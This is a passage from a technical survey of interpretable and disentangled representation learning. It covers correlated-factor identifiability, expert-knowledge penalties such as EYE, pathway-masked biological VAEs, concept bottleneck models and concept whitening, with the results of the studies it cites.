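| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

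The effect is large on the 3D shapes and small on the other two datasets, where uncorrelated factors were already more entangled. In the model with the best DCI score for size and viewing angle, one dimension changed both factors together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. The theory predicts this sum-and-difference solution. Despite the entanglement, the decoder could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data.

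Träuble and colleagues built pairs of images that differed in one factor, and chose the new value to be consistent with the correlation. Models trained on these pairs often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. This is strong evidence that pairs can overcome a misleading correlation, at least in the ideal case where exactly one factor changes each time.

A few labels also helped after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled dimensions, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02 per cent of the dataset, the entanglement of size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The correction can fail when a factor, such as colour, has no natural order, or when the two factors are spread over more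 than two dimensions.

### Requiring only that every combination is possible

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with a weaker assumption. A distribution has *factorised support* if every combination of its dimensions' possible values can occur, however rarely. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can also stand on sand.

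Their penalty discourages missing combinations of latent values. For each pair of latent dimensions, it combines every value of one dimension in a batch with every value of the other, finds the combination farthest from any real code, and adds that distance to the loss. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing, and each is at a distance of 1 from the nearest code. Adding one image at each missing point reduces the penalty to zero, even if a thousand others lie at the original two points.

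This excludes the rotated square from the earlier discussion of linear mixtures, whose diamond shape leaves the corners empty, but it does not exclude the mixed position codes c₁ and c₂, which fill their square evenly. Roth and colleagues do not prove identifiability. Their method, like the β-VAE, relies on the architecture to determine which of the remaining solutions the network learns.

A study of more than 20,000 models used correlated data for training and uncorrelated data for testing. The table gives median DCI disentanglement. In the "shared cause" columns, one factor was correlated with all the others.

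| Dataset | β-VAE, no correlation | With support penalty | β-VAE, shared cause | With support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| dSprites | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Robot arm | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The penalty improves the score in every row, and on the robot arm the best results came from setting β to zero, which removes the pressure towards independence. But 0.16 is still a poor score, so the penalty does not solve correlated factors on the harder datasets. It may be more useful for choosing between models, since computing it requires no labels and Roth and colleagues found that a low value on the training data went with better disentanglement on the test data.

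### Factors that act in perpendicular directions

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add a condition on the decoder to the requirement that every combination is possible, and prove that the two together can identify correlated factors. If f turns factors into observations, then at every point

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

Small changes to different factors must move the output in perpendicular directions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* introduced this condition in 2021 as a way to find independent factors. Simon and colleagues treat it as part of the definition of a factor.

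The condition excludes the mixed position codes. With the object's position as the output, changing c₁ and changing c₂ move the object in perpendicular directions when it is at the centre of the square. When it is at (0.84, 0.50), the two directions are about 117 degrees apart, so the condition fails.

It does not exclude everything. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position could be two distances along the sides or a distance and an angle from one point. Both descriptions move the ball in perpendicular directions. Simple rotations of the axes also preserve right angles. A second condition has to settle the choice, and Simon and colleagues prove a result for each of two options:

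- The factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian. As in linear independent component analysis, non-Gaussianity removes the last rotation.
- The factors may be dependent, but each has a bounded range and every combination of values is possible.

On a rectangular field, the two distances along the sides occur in every combination, but the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. The second option therefore selects the distances along the sides. On the bend of a running track, it would select distance and angle instead. The shape of the data's range thus determines which description counts as true.

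The proof for dependent factors compares two models that fit the same data:

1. Rescale the factors of both models so that each set fills a cube. The map from one set to the other then takes the cube to itself.
2. Because both models satisfy the orthogonality condition, this map acts at each point as a separate rescaling of each axis, then a rotation or reflection R, then another separate rescaling.
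3. The map takes faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, this forces R to do nothing except reorder the axes or reverse their signs.
4. All the edges that meet at a corner have the same R, so R does not change there when any single factor varies.
5. By a further assumption, R then cannot change when several factors vary together. Since the functions are smooth enough for their behaviour at one point to determine them everywhere, R is the same throughout the cube.

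Only the order of the factors and the scale of each remain undetermined. The proof depends on the assumption in step 5, which is easy to miss. Simon and colleagues justify it by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would belong to none of them. The assumption is hard to check for a real dataset because it concerns the relation between any two permitted models.

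Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem allows any generating process and they restrict the process. Some familiar concepts do not satisfy their restriction. In a picture of a horizontal bar, moving the left end and moving the right end affect different pixels, so the two effects are orthogonal. The effects of changing the left end's position and the bar's width are not orthogonal, because changing either one while holding the other fixed moves the right end. Left-end position and width are both reasonable concepts, but together they do not count as factors under this definition.

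The experiments used *normalising flows*, invertible networks that assign an exact probability to each observation. Across 720 models, adding an orthogonality penalty substantially improved recovery of both independent and dependent factors. The table gives averages for six independent factors.

| Model | Mean correlation | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
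| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

These data were built to satisfy the assumptions, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often it applies. Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues also added a loss to keep codes inside the expected range, which requires some knowledge of that range. The penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

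They did test the underlying idea on images by removing it from a β-VAE. When they replaced the encoder's Gaussian noise with a more flexible distribution, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on the 3D shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The pressure towards independence was unchanged, so the drop is further evidence for Rolínek and colleagues' finding that the form of the noise produces much of the disentanglement.

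### Independence at a single point

In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) uses Riemannian independent component analysis (RICA) to look for factors around one chosen observation x₀, rather than one set of factors that describes the whole dataset. The reason is that many useful encoders are not invertible, so no decoder can serve as the generating process.

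The method needs the probability density of the data and a *metric*, a rule for measuring small distances between observations. A pretrained encoder can supply the metric: the distance between two nearby images is roughly the distance between their codes. RICA describes each observation near x₀ by the direction and length of the shortest path to it. These coordinates s are unique except for a rotation or reflection of the axes, which RICA chooses so that, at x₀,

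∂² log p(s)/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j.

Here the mixed derivative has to be zero at only one point, whereas the proof for linear mixtures required it to be zero everywhere. A zero at one point is necessary for independence but far from sufficient.

To find the axes, RICA computes a matrix that Cunningham calls the disentanglement tensor,

D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric.

The first term contains the second derivatives of the log-density, where ρ is the density relative to the volume defined by the metric. The second term corrects for the curvature of the space and is zero if the space is flat. The eigenvectors of D are the required axes. They are unique up to order and sign if the eigenvalues all differ. If two eigenvalues are equal, their axes can be rotated by any angle in the plane they span.

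RICA therefore does not need non-Gaussian factors. In flat space, a Gaussian factor with variance σ² has the eigenvalue −1/σ², so Gaussian factors with different variances have different eigenvalues. The metric makes this possible by fixing the scale of each direction, a scale that ordinary independent component analysis leaves unknown. A poorly chosen metric would give the wrong axes.

Suitable axes also exist at every point of every smooth density, because any symmetric matrix can be diagonalised. Finding them is therefore not evidence that the data have independent factors. For two correlated Gaussian factors with equal variance in flat space, RICA returns their sum and difference, the same mixtures that an independence penalty favours.

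Cunningham simulated 32 to 36 sources in four kinds of space, including a sphere and a torus, and presented each space in two coordinate systems. RICA had a mean correlation of 1.00 in all eight cases. A standard linear method ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 and a nonlinear one from 0.35 to 0.90, depending heavily on the coordinates. RICA used the true metric and density, which nobody has for real images, so these simulations check the mathematics. RICA failed when the eigenvalues were almost equal or when observations lay so far from x₀ that the shortest paths no longer determined the coordinates.

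For a pretrained encoder, the exact calculation needs third derivatives of the network and the log-density of the data. Cunningham leaves a practical version to future work. Even with a practical version, an axis found at one image would not necessarily mean the same thing at another, so a label such as "size" would hold only near the first image.

### Data without known factors

Träuble, Roth, Simon, Cunningham and their colleagues measured recovery on data with known factors. Khemakhem and colleagues also tried iVAE on brain scans, where the factors are unknown. They used the recovered components to infer which regions around the hippocampus influence which others, and compared the result with known anatomical connections. Two of the inferred links did not match a direct anatomical connection, but both could be indirect effects. An earlier method made errors that indirect effects could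 not explain. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a plausible map of influences does not establish that each component is a true factor.

Researchers can test some of the assumptions without knowing the factors. For iVAE, they can check whether a model achieves independence within each of many time segments. Failure casts doubt on the assumption behind iVAE. Independence alone is not a sufficient test because some transformation can always produce it, but independence within every segment is much harder to produce by accident. For methods that use pairs, researchers can check whether few dimensions change in pairs kept out of training. Passing such a test makes the guarantee more credible, but people may still have no name for the recovered factors.

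## Expert knowledge as a penalty on weights

In medicine and biology, experts can often name the relevant factors before training starts. Doctors know many of the risk factors for an infection, and databases list the genes involved in a given cellular process. A designer can use such a list to penalise some weights more than others. Depending on the design, the model then relies on the listed variables where the data allow it, or each latent dimension mainly affects the genes on its own list.

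### Credible linear models

Suppose a linear model predicts a patient's risk from two features that always have the same value, and doctors recognise only one of them as a risk factor. The prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, so the data cannot determine how to divide that sum between them. The absolute-value penalty, or lasso, is the same for every division into non-negative weights. Training may therefore put all the weight on the unrecognised feature, even though the other would predict risk equally well.

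Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, call a linear model *credible* if it meets two conditions:

- Within a group of correlated features that matter for the prediction, the features that experts named have mostly nonzero weights, and the rest have mostly zero weights.
- The model predicts about as well as models trained with other penalties.

The second condition protects against bad advice. If the named features turn out to be irrelevant, a credible model should drop them.

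One way to meet the first condition is to penalise the squares of the known features' weights, which keeps them all, and the absolute values of the other weights, which removes most of them. For one known feature with weight a and one unknown feature with weight b, an equal mix gives a penalty proportional to ½a² + |b|. Each further increase in a adds more to the penalty than the last, while increases in b always add the same amount. Once a reaches 1, increasing b adds less than increasing a. If the weights must sum to 1, the penalty is smallest when a is 1 and b is 0, but if they must sum to 3, it is smallest when a is 1 and b is 2. Weights tend to be larger when the penalty is weak, so this model becomes less credible as λ falls. Changing the mix to favour the known feature more strongly lets a grow larger before b is preferred, but Wang and colleagues found that it made predictions worse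 when λ was large.

Their solution is the EYE penalty (for "expert yielded estimates"). Let θ be the vector of weights, and let r be 1 for each feature that experts named and 0 for the others. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

EYE(θ) = ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁ + √(‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁² + ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂²).

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖·‖₂² is the sum of squares. For the two features, the penalty is |b| + √(b² + a²). The table compares three penalties when the weights must sum to 1.

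| Known weight, other weight | Lasso | Sum of squares | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

EYE is the only one of these penalties that is lowest when the known feature has all the weight. This holds whatever the weights sum to, because doubling both weights doubles the penalty. For two features, since √(b² + a²) is at least |a|, the penalty is at least |a| + |b|, which is at least |a + b|. The penalty is |a + b| when the known feature has all the weight, and it is higher for the same sum whenever b is not zero. Wang and colleagues prove the same result for models that have other features too.

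If experts named both features, EYE reduces to √(a² + b²), which is lowest for an even split, so the model keeps both. If they named neither, EYE reduces to twice the lasso penalty.

The preference for known features is deliberately mild. Moving a tenth of the weight to the unknown feature raises the penalty only from 1 to about 1.006, so the model can still use the unknown feature if it predicts slightly better and the two are not perfectly correlated.

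### Two tests on patients

Wang and colleagues first predicted which hospital patients would develop an infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium. They had records of 143,602 hospital stays and 4,739 yes-or-no features, 264 of which corresponded to known risk factors. They trained on the earlier years and tested on the most recent one. They then predicted deaths in intensive care from 130 features of 4,000 patients. The known features were the patient's age and the 15 measurements in an established severity score.

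They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. To measure overlap with the experts, they ranked the features by the size of their weights and calculated the average precision, which is 1 if all the known features come first.

| Model | Infection: AUC | Infection: overlap | Death: AUC | Death: overlap |
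|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Lasso with a lower penalty on known features | 0.764 | 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.300 |
| Known features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

EYE greatly increased the overlap but slightly reduced accuracy. A random ranking would have an overlap of about 0.06 for infection and 0.12 for death, so the lasso did no better than chance at ranking known risk factors first. The infection model that used only known features was much less accurate, which means much of the EYE model's accuracy must come from features outside the list.

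For the last row, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the experts are wrong by shuffling r, so that it marked random features as known. For infection, accuracy hardly changed and the overlap was very low, which they take as a sign that EYE can disregard incorrect expert knowledge. Their interpretation suggests that they measured overlap with the shuffled list. If so, the result for deaths is less reassuring, because the model ranked randomly chosen features almost as highly as it had ranked the real risk factors, and its AUC fell by only about 0.02. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features are so strongly correlated that either list can support good predictions. In that case, a high overlap shows that the data are compatible with the experts' list, but not that the list is right.

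### Penalties on input gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so a penalty like EYE cannot be applied to it directly. The nearest equivalent is the *input gradient*, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight itself. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an annotator to mark inputs that should not matter, and penalise the gradients there:

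cost = prediction loss + λ₁ × Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. ŷ_nk is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and the first sum runs over all examples and inputs. An annotator can mark different inputs in each example, such as the background of each photograph. Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be.

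They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training but only 55 per cent in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same level the network reached on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the penalty changes what the network uses, because a network that still relied on the squares would have done poorly on the test images.

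The strength λ₁ is hard to choose in the usual way, by picking the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out images contain the same misleading squares, a network that uses the squares would still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the prediction loss and the gradient penalty are about equal in size.

An expert may need to annotate only a few examples. In another experiment, two different rules about the colours of pixels classified small images equally well, and ordinary training always found the same one. Marking the pixels used by that first rule in 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the dataset, was enough to make the network learn the other rule, provided every training batch included marked images. Ross and colleagues also describe a version without an annotator. They train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant,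 and train another. On the digits, the second network no longer relied on the squares. An expert still has to choose between the resulting networks, since accuracy on the training data does not show which one relies on the right features.

The method controls which inputs matter but gives no meaning to the hidden units. It also needs inputs that people can judge. An annotator can mark a grey square, but may have no opinion about a single pixel or about one coordinate of a word vector.

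### Latent dimensions named by gene sets

Biologists have lists that can give meaning to hidden units. Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and public databases group genes into *pathways*, sets of genes that contribute to the same process. VEGA, a variational autoencoder that Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, has one latent dimension for each gene set. Its decoder is a single linear layer:

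predicted activity of gene i = Σ_j M_ij × w_ij × z_j, with w_ij ≥ 0 (leaving out constants).

The mask M_ij is 1 if gene i belongs to set j and 0 otherwise. A dimension named "interferon signalling" can therefore affect only the genes in that set. A higher value of that dimension can only raise their predicted activity.

The mask prevents the rotations that undermine independence penalties. Suppose one set contains genes 1 and 2, and another contains genes 3 and 4. Rotating their two dimensions by 45 degrees would make each dimension affect all four genes, which the mask doesn't allow. But if two sets contain nearly the same genes, the mask hardly distinguishes between their dimensions. The prior also discourages correlated dimensions, so the model may arbitrarily use one set and ignore the other. Seninge and colleagues reduce this problem with dropout, which switches off random dimensions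 during training to encourage the model to use both sets.

The mask restricts only the decoder. The encoder is an ordinary deep network that can compute the interferon dimension from any genes, including genes outside the set. The name therefore describes which genes the dimension can affect, but it still has to be tested whether the dimension follows the pathway's activity. VEGA also has a few unnamed dimensions connected to every gene, to account for genes that belong to no set. Seninge and colleagues recommend at most 16 of these, to preserve the biological signal in the named dimensions.

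A fixed mask relies on the database being complete. *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) presents expiMap, which lets a dimension affect genes outside its set but adds the absolute value of each such weight to the loss. Another penalty can shrink all the weights of a dimension to zero at once, which switches off redundant gene sets. New dimensions without a gene set can capture what the database lacks, and an independence penalty keeps them from duplicating the existing ones.

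*Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the mask in the encoder instead. Its model, SENA-discrepancy-VAE, computes a unit for each pathway, multiplying the weights of genes outside the pathway by a small number λ. It then combines many pathway units into each latent factor.

The choice of λ affects both reconstruction accuracy and what each unit represents. With 105 latent factors, a strict mask (λ = 0) gave a reconstruction error about 7 per cent higher than an encoder without a mask, while λ = 0.1 removed this increase. But each pathway has fewer than 30 genes, and the data contain 5,000. If every trained weight had size 1, the genes in a 20-gene pathway would have a total weight of 20, while the 4,980 genes outside it would have a total of 498 after multiplication by λ = 0.1. Training need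 not produce equal weights, but a small λ alone does not ensure that a unit mainly reflects its own pathway.

### Does a dimension follow its pathway?

One way to check whether the dimensions are named correctly is to change the cells in a known way. Interferon-β is a signalling protein that triggers a strong response in immune cells. In both VEGA and expiMap, the dimensions for interferon signalling clearly separated treated cells from untreated ones. Correctly named dimensions should do this, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the treatment changes the activity of many genes.

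A better test compares the dimension with a measurement that the decoder could not connect to it. Seninge and colleagues compared VEGA's cell-division dimension with MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells that is not in the dimension's gene set. The two agreed well (R² = 0.64). The encoder may have received MKI67 as an input, but training could not reward the dimension for reconstructing it.

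Lotfollahi and colleagues tested whether expiMap could recover information they had withheld. They trained it without B cells (a type of immune cell), without interferon-treated cells, and without the main gene sets for either. They then gave it data containing both kinds of cell and added four dimensions, one with a B-cell gene set and three with no gene set. The B-cell dimension used 84 genes, 66 of them from its set. This overlap is weak evidence, because the penalty discouraged the use of genes outside the set. One of the dimensions with no gene set separated treated from untreated cells, which is more convincing because it was learned without a gene set as a guide.

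The most direct intervention is to disable a gene and check whether the units for its pathways change. De la Fuente and colleagues used data from experiments that had disabled individual genes in leukaemia cells. For each gene, they divided the average change in the units whose pathways contain it by the average change in all other units. The ratio was above 1 for almost all of the 37 genes they could test, and far above 10 for two of them.

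Part of this response may be automatic, because the disabled gene was itself an input to the network, with full weight only in the units for its own pathways. A drop in its measured activity would therefore change those units even if the rest of the pathway did not respond. Repeating the test with the disabled gene removed from the input would settle this. Of the six pairs of disabled gene and pathway unit with the largest responses, only one involved a pathway that contained the gene. De la Fuente and colleagues see the other five as biological patterns that the model discovered, but they could also mean that those units respond to something other than their named pathway.

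### Replacing the gene sets with random ones

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether real pathways improve the predictions of 15 networks that use pathways in their design and predict outcomes such as survival from genetic data. They replaced the links between genes and pathways with random links, kept the number of connections the same, and trained each version 20 times. The random version predicted significantly better for three networks, and the other twelve showed no significant difference.

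Random pathways also led to similar biological findings. Of the 100 features most important to a network called DeepKEGG, 21 were already known to be related to tumours when the network used real pathways, compared with 20 when it used random ones. Researchers often present such a list as evidence that a network has learned real biology, but here the same evidence would have been available for a network whose pathway names were meaningless.

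This is strong evidence that neither accuracy nor the rediscovery of known genes can validate the names of the units. It doesn't show that the named dimensions of VEGA or expiMap are wrong, since Caranzano and colleagues studied predictive networks and did not test whether individual units followed their pathways. The same control would be useful for autoencoders. If a dimension with a random gene set separated interferon-treated cells as well as the real interferon dimension does, the separation would be little evidence that the name is right.

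### Stability across random seeds

Retraining the model does not change the gene set attached to a dimension, but it can change the dimension's values and its importance for a prediction. Birk, Bonafonte-Pardàs and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative characterization of cell niches in spatially resolved omics data*, extended the masked decoder to tissue samples, with gene sets that describe communication between neighbouring cells. They found encouraging evidence on the values: when they retrained their model, NicheCompass, with different seeds, the gene-set activities and the tissue regions it identified were closely aligned. When they trained it with smaller collections of gene sets, it found similar regions but explained them by different biology, so the explanation depends on which gene sets the designer provides.

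The importance of each unit is less stable, at least in predictive networks. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) used 50 different seeds to retrain P-NET, which predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the importance of many units changed, and in two layers the unit ranked first in the published network usually ranked second. In DTox, another network of this kind, the correlation between two runs' importance scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. When several units carry similar information, different runs can rely on different ones, much as the lasso can select either of two correlated features.

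Averaging over many runs reduces this variation but leaves a bias. Some pathway units have many more connections than others and tend to receive high scores regardless of the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias by training P-NET on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs. The scores were reproducible, and their correlation with the scores from the real data was 0.48.

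Subtracting the scores for shuffled labels gave more specific results. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, remained important, but TP53, which is involved in many cancers and pathways, did not. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The correction reduced the correlations between importance scores for different cancers from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47. Much of the biology that the four cancers had seemed to share was probably due to the wiring of the network.

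### Agreement, correctness and readability

A model can rely on the variables that experts consider important and still be wrong about their effects. Ross and colleagues recall a model trained on patients who had been in hospital with pneumonia. It learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission, because patients with asthma had received better care. Using the model to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. EYE would not prevent this error, since it depends only on the size of each weight, not its sign. If doctors listed asthma as a known risk factor, a large negative weight for asthma would still count as consistent with their knowledge.

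Agreement with published research is also weak evidence if researchers look for it only after seeing the result. In SENA-discrepancy-VAE, disabling the gene JUN affected a latent factor associated with hydrogen peroxide production. JUN does not belong to that pathway, but de la Fuente and colleagues cite a study that links it to oxidative stress. The link may be real, but it would be more convincing if they had predicted it, because a much-studied gene has published links to many processes.

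Readability is a separate matter. In the infection task, about 95 of the EYE model's 4,739 weights were not close to zero, compared with about 680 for the lasso. A doctor could read 95 weights, whether or not they were right. In SENA-discrepancy-VAE, each pathway unit has a name a biologist would understand, but each latent factor combines many of these units. De la Fuente and colleagues display the factors as word clouds of pathway names, so readers must work out what the pathways have in common.

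## Layers that assign each axis or filter to one concept

A gene set specifies which genes a dimension may affect, but not which cells have the pathway switched on. Some datasets do label the concepts in each example, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or the colour of a bird's wing, so training can compare a unit's output with the labels directly. This removes the ambiguity that independence penalties cannot resolve, but it does not guarantee that the unit responds to the concept itself or that it encodes nothing else.

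### Predicting the concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a set of labelled concepts from the input, then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). One network, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept. A second, usually much smaller network, f, turns the scores into the prediction f(g(x)). Almost any network can be converted by giving one of its layers one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit with its label. Steerling-8B is a language model that applies the same idea.

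Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent:* g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- *Sequential:* g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint:* both learn together, by minimising the loss for the answer plus λ times the sum of the losses for the concepts.

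In joint training, a small λ lets the units represent their concepts less accurately if that improves the answer. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. In one, the models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, they identified 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the knee task and the percentage of mistakes for the bird task. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors are those of linear probes.

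| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by two to seven percentage points. In both tasks, training on the concepts recovered them more accurately than probing an ordinary network did.

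A user can also correct a concept score and let f recompute the answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values, the error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This is direct evidence for step 5, that the output depends on the units. However, the corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a doctor's corrections would sometimes be wrong. Correcting a score also changes only the model's estimate of the patient's condition. Swelling may be good evidence of arthritis, so correcting its score can improve the prediction even if reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

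Corrections worked best in the independent model, whose f was trained on true labels. In a joint model trained on the knees with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Its units evidently encoded something other than the concepts they were named after, and f relied on that.

### What the bird labels reward

A concept error of 3 per cent suggests that the units for the birds are correctly named, but the labelling method weakens this evidence. Koh and colleagues reduced errors in the original annotations by taking a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every picture of a crow is labelled "black wings". All pictures of a species share the same 112 labels, so a network that recognises the species could give every label correctly without detecting the individual features, even when a feature such as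 the wing is out of sight.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original ones, in which an annotator had described each picture separately. The two sets agreed on only about 82 per cent of picture-concept pairs. If the annotators were right, a network that reported what is visible in each picture would therefore score about 82 per cent on the species-wide labels. A network can reach 97 per cent only by also predicting features typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

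Saralajew and colleagues then built a model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could see where the evidence came from. When they trained it on the species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80 per cent of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18 per cent. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most useful part for telling species apart. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.14.

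Training on the picture-by-picture labels reduced the problem. The figure for the body rose to 46 per cent and the figure for the head fell to 59, but tails and legs stayed below 10. The choice of labels therefore matters as much as the design of the layer. It also affects corrections. If the "curved beak" unit has learned to signal a species, a user who corrects it after looking at the beak gives f a value whose meaning differs from the one f learned.

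The picture-by-picture labels also contain too little information to explain the models' accuracy. Classifiers given the true labels for each picture identified the species only 37.5 per cent of the time, about half as often as the usual bottleneck models. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a network can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but the rest is probably concept leakage.

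### Rotating a layer to fit the concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced *concept whitening*, in which the designer assigns concepts to a few axes of an existing layer and leaves the others free. The prediction therefore does not have to pass through the named concepts. Since rotating a layer need not change what the network can compute, the designer can pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

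Let z be the vector of a layer's channels for one input, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the dataset. The layer then works as follows:

1. Subtract μ, so that the average of every channel is zero.
2. Multiply by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The new channels all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Statisticians call such data *white*.
3. Multiply by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). The data remain white whichever Q the designer chooses, because the covariance matrix is now the identity and QᵀIQ = I.
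4. Choose the Q that maximises the sum, over all named concepts, of the average activation that images of concept j produce on axis j.

The images that define the concepts can come from a separate collection. Chen and colleagues used cropped photographs of 80 kinds of object. Training alternates between 20 batches of the main task, with Q fixed, and a small update that moves Q towards the concepts, with everything else fixed. The concept images therefore affect only the direction of the axes, whereas a bottleneck model trains all its earlier layers to detect the concepts.

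### A worked case with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One way to whiten them is to keep z₁ and replace z₂ with (z₂ − 0.8z₁)/0.6, which removes the part that z₁ predicts and restores the variance to 1. Suppose pictures of airplanes have average channel values of (2, 1) and pictures of beds have (1, 2).

| Stage | Airplane average | Bed average |
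|---|---|---|
| Original channels | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| After whitening | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| After rotation | (2.24, 0) | (0, 2.24) |

In the original channels, the two averages point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. After whitening, they are perpendicular, but neither lies on an axis. The airplane average, for example, has a value of −1 on the second axis. A rotation of about 27 degrees puts each concept on its own axis and raises the sum in the fourth step from 4 to 4.47. A different whitening matrix would change the middle row but not the last one, because any two whitening matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection.

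### Accuracy, purity and an early "airplane" axis

Chen and colleagues replaced one normalisation layer in each of four trained scene classifiers and trained the networks for one more pass through the data. With three named concepts, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original. For example, it fell from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent in ResNet18 and rose from 55.3 to 55.5 per cent in DenseNet161. Making the axes readable therefore had little effect on accuracy in these networks, as one would expect if rotating the axes does not reduce accuracy.

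The *purity* of an axis is its AUC, here the probability that a picture of the concept scores higher on the axis than a picture of some other object. The "airplane" axis had a purity of 0.82 in the second layer of ResNet18 and 0.99 in the sixteenth. For "bed", the figures were 0.69 and 0.91. These axes were generally purer than the best single filter of an ordinary network, and purer than directions fitted to such a network after training.

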